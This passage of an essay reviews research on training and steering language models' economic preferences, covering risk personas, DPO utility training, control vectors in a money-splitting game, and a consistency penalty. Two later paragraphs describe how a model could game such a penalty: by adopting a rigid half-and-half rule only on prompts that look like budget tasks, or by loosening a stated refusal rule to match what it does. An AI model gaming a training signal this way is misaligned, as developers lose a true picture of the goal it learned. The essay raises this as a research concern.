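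Liu and colleagues call the result greater economic rationality, meaning a closer match to the persona. The experiment provides little evidence about consistency, because the prompt required the model to switch from sure amounts to the gamble exactly once. The training labels came from the models' own guesses about each persona's attitude to risk. Llama had classified 44% of the men as risk-loving but only 4% of the women, so the training may have reinforced a stereotype.

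The effects of such training may also be narrow. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train models towards chosen utility functions on financial lotteries. Training towards the most risk-seeking function made a model more willing to take financial risks but had limited influence on other kinds of risk-taking.

In a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, changed models' choices without retraining them. Their models divided a pot of money with another player who had no power to punish a low offer. Most offered close to half, and the share hardly depended on the size of the pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing. The researchers tried three ways of shifting the offers:

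- Assigning personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but very little of the variation in other models'.
- Describing the same payoffs as a currency trade moved offers towards zero. Both Llama 4 models then offered nothing.
- Control vectors changed the models' internal activations. The researchers compared the activations for prompts describing a "rationally optimizing" agent and a "fair and equitable" one, then added a multiple of the difference while the model played. Depending on the sign, offers moved towards zero or towards half, although Gemma 3 became generous only at extreme settings.

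Keeping everything and sharing equally are both perfectly consistent policies, so a control vector can replace one goal with another without changing a consistency score. Models were less consistent in a job-search task, where they chose between accepting a permanent wage and waiting for a better offer while receiving unemployment benefit. Nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit.

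### Consistent about what?

A model can bring Andrews's penalty to zero by following a rigid rule, such as spending half its budget on each good. This half-and-half rule also satisfies the stricter axiom for uncertain events, because it maximises the expected logarithm of money for a chooser that considers both events equally likely. Such a rule may well be easier to learn than a stable way of weighing goods. A model could also learn to apply it only to prompts that look like budget tasks and behave as before everywhere else.

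The penalty also doesn't determine which goal a model learns. *Self-CTRL* (2026) shows this with a related method that rewards a model when its stated rules predict its behaviour. A model that says it refuses a certain request but complies can earn the reward either by refusing or by relaxing the rule. Similarly, a model that shops for a baker in most prompts and a jam maker in the rest could reduce its penalty by ignoring the jam maker. Andrews's advice to test each role separately prevents this only if the developer knows which prompts belong to which role.

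Andrews accepts that consistency isn't enough and offers the penalty as a complement to other training signals. In the February version, he sums up the aim as "whatever the model does, it should do coherently". This is a fair answer, since a developer who also rewards useful financial advice, for example, would discourage a model from splitting every customer's money in half. But the other signals have to cover the same decisions as the penalty. Where they don't, the model may learn the easiest consistent rule.

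A developer who penalises different answers to different wordings faces the harder question of when two prompts describe the same problem. "1 point = 2 apples" and "half a point = 1 apple" clearly do. Cook and colleagues' two descriptions of the division game offer the model the same payoffs, but a person could reasonably be generous to another player and not to a bank buying currency. A penalty that treated the two descriptions as equivalent would train the model to ignore that distinction.

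Developers who know which goal they want can train for it directly, as Buchanan and Foster did with a small model's attitude to risk. Those who don't could use the penalty and then examine the resulting goal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe a method that could help in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate how heavily it must weigh each kind of mistake for the decision to make sense given those probabilities.

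A useful first experiment would train a model on budget tasks and then test it for a kind of inconsistency that the training did not penalize, such as setting selling prices for gambles that contradict its choices between them. A model that had learned only to split numbers in half would probably show no improvement.
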